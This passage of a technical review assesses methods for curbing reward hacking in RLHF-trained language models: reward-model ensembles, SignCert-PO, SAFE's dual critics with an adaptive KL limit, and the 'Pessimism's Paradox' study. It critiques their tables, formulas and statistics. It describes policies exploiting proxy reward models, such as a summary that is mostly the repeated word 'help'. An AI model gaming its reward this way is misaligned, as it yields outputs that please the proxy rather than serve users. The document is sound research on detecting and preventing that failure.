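*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a more recent paper, found much less benefit. It compares a single reward model with three smaller ones, whose scores are combined by taking the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response. The first four rows are for TL;DR summaries and the last two for the general instructions in AlpacaFarm.

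| Policy | Before RLHF | One reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The ensemble did worse than the single model on all four summarisation tests. It did better on AlpacaFarm, but only because the single model made the policies worse while the ensemble kept them close to where they started. Reward model size doesn't explain the poor result for Pythia 1B, because three full-size reward models reached only 5.9%. One of that policy's summaries was mostly the word "help" repeated. If such summaries earned high rewards, all three reward models may have overrated them, and a penalty for disagreement would then do little to lower those rewards.

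The comparison may not have been fair to the ensemble, though. The researchers tried six values of β for the single model with each of the two smallest policies. They report tuning every method by its gold win rate, but list no values of β or λ for the ensemble. Those values matter because their version of GRPO doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a different spread of rewards changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. The single model's sweep also jumped from 0.01 to 0.1, so it may have missed a better value in between.

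The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. For each response, it calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of the advantage:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the list of features that the final layer receives, and h̄ is its average over the group. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold set for each batch. Suppose ε = 0.1 and h is 2 units from h̄. An advantage of 0.5 has Δ = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so it is multiplied by 0.6. An advantage of 0.1 has Δ = 0.1/2 = 0.05, so it is multiplied by −1, which reverses the direction of the update.

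With Pythia 1B and β = 0.01, SignCert-PO raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. Much of the gain came from preventing a late decline, since the policy trained without it had reached 55.8% during training. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Reducing the influence of uncertain rewards therefore worked well alongside a KL penalty but did not replace it.

### Two value critics and an adaptive limit

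Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, combines KL control with a different kind of ensemble. Instead of several judges, it uses one reward model and two value critics, which forecast the reward. SAFE combines their forecasts, V₁ and V₂, with a soft minimum:

V = −α · log(½ · (exp(−V₁/α) + exp(−V₂/α)))

This is the pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues with two members and α in place of β, but applying it to forecasts has a different effect. The advantage is the reward minus the forecast, so a lower forecast makes the advantage larger. If the reward is 1 and the critics forecast 0.5 and 0.1, the average forecast gives an advantage of 0.7 and the lower one gives 0.9. This conflicts with Maity's argument that pessimistic forecasts make the policy less responsive to sudden jumps in reward. After computing the advantages, SAFE standardises them across the batch, which removes any pessimism common to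 all prompts, but disagreement between the critics on a prompt still raises its advantages.

SAFE penalises KL divergence only above a limit τ, which stays between 0.1 and 0.6 nats per token. The penalty is proportional to

(KL − τ)² · max(0.5, 2/(H + 0.1))

where H is the policy's entropy. With a divergence of 0.5 and a limit of 0.3, the result is 0.073 if the entropy is 1 and 0.020 if it is 4. A narrow policy therefore gets a stronger penalty than a varied one for the same drift.

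A PID controller raises the limit when the smoothed reward rises faster than a target rate of 0.001 per step and lowers it when the reward rises more slowly. The reward would also rise quickly when a policy has just found a way to exploit the reward model, so the controller could raise the limit when it should be lowering it. The target rate is also unrealistic for a whole run. Over 2,000 steps it would add 2 points to the reward, but no run reached 0.75, so the controller probably spent most of training lowering the limit.

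Maity trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model for 2,000 steps on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with an 8B reward model. An earlier version of the method used the two critics with a simpler KL penalty.

| Measure | PPO | Earlier version | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward over the run | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Mean reward over the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| Peak reward | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.748 |
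| Drops in reward of more than 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the value critics' loss | 28 | 1,256 | 435 |

SAFE's reward was steadier than PPO's, but the two had the same peak and ended at almost the same level. The two critics alone don't explain the improvement, since the earlier version had them and did worse than PPO. Maity didn't test the other components separately.

The reported statistical significance is also greatly overstated. The test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁵, but it treats successive training steps as independent. They aren't, because each policy is only a small update of the previous one. Maity reports no repeat runs, so the difference between two crashes and none could be due to chance. The experiment also had no gold reward, and Maity presents SAFE's resistance to reward hacking only as a hypothesis.

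The KL figures are inconsistent too. SAFE's mean divergence is 0.173 nats in one table and −0.053 in another. The earlier version averaged −0.241. Single batches can give negative estimates by chance, but an average that far below zero over 2,000 steps suggests a measurement problem. For example, the code may have sampled responses with settings that changed the policy's probabilities. SAFE applies no penalty to a negative estimate, so such an error could weaken the control that the experiment was meant to test.

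### Can a conservative start make reward hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that too much caution early in training can lead to more reward hacking later. They trained three versions of a 14B Qwen3 policy with DPO, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They trained each version further on GSM8K problems, with the mean score of three 1.7B reward models as the training reward, and used answer accuracy as the gold reward. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as β increased.

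They attribute the damage to the DPO stage, but the second stage also differed between the three policies. Its KL penalty was the average squared log-ratio multiplied by

κ = β/Q

where Q is a percentile of the absolute log-ratios in the batch. The same β appears in both stages, so at equal drift the most conservative policy also had a KL coefficient 7.7 times as large as the least conservative one. Either stage could therefore have caused the difference. Dividing by Q also lowers κ as the policy drifts, from 0.5 at Q = 2 nats to 0.05 at Q = 20 nats when β = 1. An ordinary KL controller would do the opposite once the divergence passed its target.

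A more serious problem is that the damage score depends on accuracy at the start of training. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtract the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. A positive gap means that the proxy has grown faster than accuracy, which is the sign of hacking. The gaps were mostly negative, and for the smallest β they reached about −3 million. This could happen if the first batch had no correct answers. The formula would then divide later accuracy by the constant that prevents division by zero, about 0.00000012, and an accuracy of 36% would become about 3 million. The damage score ignores negative gaps, so the policy with the smallest β may have scored well largely because of its starting accuracy.

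The measurements don't support the paper's explanation for the paradox, which is that a larger β makes the DPO policy less varied and so moves its responses away from the reward models' training data. The three policies had almost the same entropy, at 0.81 to 0.82, and responses from the policy with the largest β were closer to the training data. The proof in the appendix also shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of the paper's claim.

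With only three policies, a perfect ranking by β would occur by chance one time in six. Disagreement between the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. The experiment had no run with a single reward model and no penalty for disagreement, so it can't show whether the ensemble helped. Conservative early training may sometimes backfire, but this experiment is only weak evidence of that.

### Ensembles with a changing β

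No published study seems to have varied both the ensemble and the KL schedule. Coste and colleagues compared ensembles only at constant values of β, while Ackermann and colleagues tested their schedule of decreasing β with a single reward model.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests that lowering β strengthens both the variance penalty and the effect of errors that ensemble members share. Under the schedule of Ackermann and colleagues, β falls to β/i in stage i, so the variance penalty multiplies a response's weight by exp(−iλD/β). For response B with a starting β of 1, this factor falls from 0.38 in the first stage to 0.14 in the second and 0.05 in the third. Over the same stages, a shared error that overrates a response by one point would multiply its weight by 2.7, then 7.4, then 20. Reference resets have the same optimum at each stage, so both effects would grow in the same way.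 A falling β should therefore suit an ensemble whose members make different errors, but could be dangerous if they share errors.

Sahoo and colleagues propose a schedule that lowers the KL coefficient β when disagreement between the judges grows, but they haven't tested it. If the reward included a variance penalty, lowering β would give that penalty more weight relative to the KL term just as disagreement became more common. With the plain mean, which they used in their experiment, it would only weaken the KL penalty as the judges became less reliable. Banerjee and Gopalan's method instead strengthens the KL penalty on responses whose scores disagree.

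A direct test would need at least four sets of runs, one for each pairing of a single judge or an ensemble with a constant or changing β. Each set would need its own tuning and several random seeds. The gold reward would have to come from a source that shares as few errors as possible with the judges.
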